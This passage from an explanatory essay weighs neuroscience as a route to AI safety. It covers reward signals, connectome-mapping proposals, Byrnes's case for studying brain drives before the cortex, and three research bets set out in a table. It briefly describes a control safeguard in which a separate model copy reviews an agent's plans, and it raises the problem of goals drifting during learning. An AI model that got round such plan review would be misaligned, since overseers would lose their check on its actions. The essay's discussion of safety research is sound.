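so an experimenter who recorded the error δ and knew the animal's expectations could calculate the reward. On the second trial of the juice example in an earlier section, the error was 0.5, the light's value was 0.5 and nothing followed the juice, so the reward was 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. In a real brain, different dopamine neurons carry different signals, which change with the animal's internal state. The experimenter would also have to estimate its expectations separately.

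Neuroscience has progressed slowly compared with AI. The number of neurons that researchers can record with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years, which would multiply it by 2.5 in seven years. Mineault and colleagues think that enough funding could cut the doubling time to two years, for an elevenfold gain. The computation used in AI doubles every 6 to 10 months, and even at the slower rate it would grow more than 300-fold over the same seven years. In a summary of the survey, Mineault and colleagues call it a justified criticism that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to affect AI. Part of their answer is that the work is "default good", because medicine and basic neuroscience will still gain if the benefit to AI safety turns out to be small.

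Marblestone and Payne, two of the survey's co-authors, have since proposed a budget for part of it in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the complete wiring, or connectome, of five small-mammal brains. They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which bonds with one mate), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in a cooperative colony). Nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, they write, and comparing these brains might show which circuits account for the social differences. The proposal also serves their own organisations, since Marblestone co-founded the group that developed its funding model and Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing cheaper mapping methods. On a smaller scale, the non-profit Foresight Institute takes applications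 all year for research on neurotechnology and safe AI.

### Could the research make things worse?

Neuroscientists who discovered how the brain learns would also have discovered how to build the AI that Byrnes fears. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the algorithm was known, because it would need few chips.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that researchers should work out the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, ideally long before. If researchers understood the cortex first, engineers would have a powerful learner but wouldn't know how to make it compassionate, even if they wanted to. He believes neuroscience is heading that way, because almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He also considers these regions easier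 to understand, because the cortex repeats one design while the hypothalamus contains hundreds of special-purpose circuits.

Byrnes favours wiring maps because he thinks they would help much more with the hypothalamus than with the cortex. Learning produces most of the connections in an adult cortex, so mapping them is like copying out the weights of a trained language model, which reveals only indirectly what program trained it. The genome specifies the wiring of the hypothalamus, so that wiring is much of what researchers want to know. He also expects another map of the cortex to add little, because neuroscientists already have a great many papers on its structure. He admits that maps of the hypothalamus would still need years of interpretation and further experiments, and that human social drives may differ even from a chimpanzee's.

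The maps may also arrive late. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was "not crazy" to hope for a complete primate connectome in the 2020s. A software engineer in the Princeton laboratory that had led the mapping of a whole adult fruit-fly brain replied that a mouse connectome might take about a decade, and a primate one a few decades. The main bottleneck was that people still had to proofread the computer's tracing of neurons. Marblestone and Payne promise their first mouse map by the end of the project's second year, counting on new methods such as E11's labeling of neurons with molecular barcodes.

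Some critics doubt that anyone can separate the safe knowledge from the dangerous kind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against research aimed at running a copy of a particular human mind on a computer. A complete copy might be very useful, since it would have human values. But researchers would produce partial copies first, and AI companies would use whatever made those copies capable. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make the result more capable and less human. The essayist thinks solving anything from 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad, and believes only "a little bit" in Byrnes's exemption for wiring maps. Ordinary neuroscience worries the essayist less, because it isn't trying to build a working brain.

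By either standard, parts of the roadmap look risky. Mineault and colleagues recommend simulating the whole mouse cortex within seven years, the part of the brain Byrnes would leave until last. Marblestone and Payne would publish every map openly, including those of the cortex, and they promote the maps as templates for energy-efficient computer chips as well as for kinder AI.

Research on the brain's drives is also hard to separate from research on how the brain learns. An engineer who wanted to install a drive would have to know how it attaches to learned concepts, and Byrnes places the thought assessors that do this in the learning subsystem. Research on reward signals can also advance AI capabilities. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes how neuroscience could help close three gaps in those capabilities, including brittle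 learning. One of the principles it recommends is learning under the control of neuromodulators, the family of brain chemicals that includes dopamine. Studying the hypothalamus first probably reduces this hazard, but the advantage shrinks as researchers move from what the drives are to how they teach the cortex.

How much it matters whether researchers study the cortex or the steering subsystem depends on the forecast. A former member of O'Reilly's laboratory who now works on extended language models once kept some of his theories of human thought unpublished, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. He now thinks publishing them wouldn't have done so, because language models have overtaken brain-like methods. If he is right, studying the cortex is fairly harmless and studying the steering subsystem does little for AI safety. If Byrnes is right, the risk of studying the cortex and the safety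 benefit of studying the steering subsystem are both large.

### Three bets

Researchers can focus on current language models, on language models with lasting memory and better planning, or on a brain-like successor. The same computational neuroscientist works on the second option and describes this research as a neglected middle way between testing current systems and theorising about ideal agents. He tries to predict how added memory would change a model's goals, and he develops safeguards, such as having a separate copy of the model review each plan before the agent acts on it.

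| Bet | If language models persist | If developers extend them | If a brain-like design replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make current models safer | Pays in full, starting now | Pays in part, since tests of frozen weights lose value once the weights change | Pays little, apart from general tools for inspecting and containing AI |
| Prepare for models that remember and plan | Pays a little, through better review of agents' plans | Pays most | Pays in part, through work on keeping goals stable during learning |
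| Study drives and reward functions | Pays almost nothing for AI safety, though medicine may gain | Pays little unless the agent keeps learning from reward | Pays most, if researchers understand the drives before others build the learner |

No bet is best on every criterion. The first deserves most of the field's effort while companies are selling language models to millions of people, but it already gets it. In the illustrative middle figures from an earlier section, AI with lasting memory but no human-like drives is twice as likely as the full brain-like forecast, which favours the second bet over the third. The third has the fewest people and the longest delays, so a modest increase in effort now could achieve more than a large one after a breakthrough. Its safest projects study what an agent should find rewarding without explaining how the cortex learns.

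A researcher who can't choose between the last two bets could work on how an agent's goals change as it learns, a problem that matters to both. Byrnes wrote two essays on it in 2025. He says he is still quite confused about the problem and isn't sure he stands by everything in the second essay.
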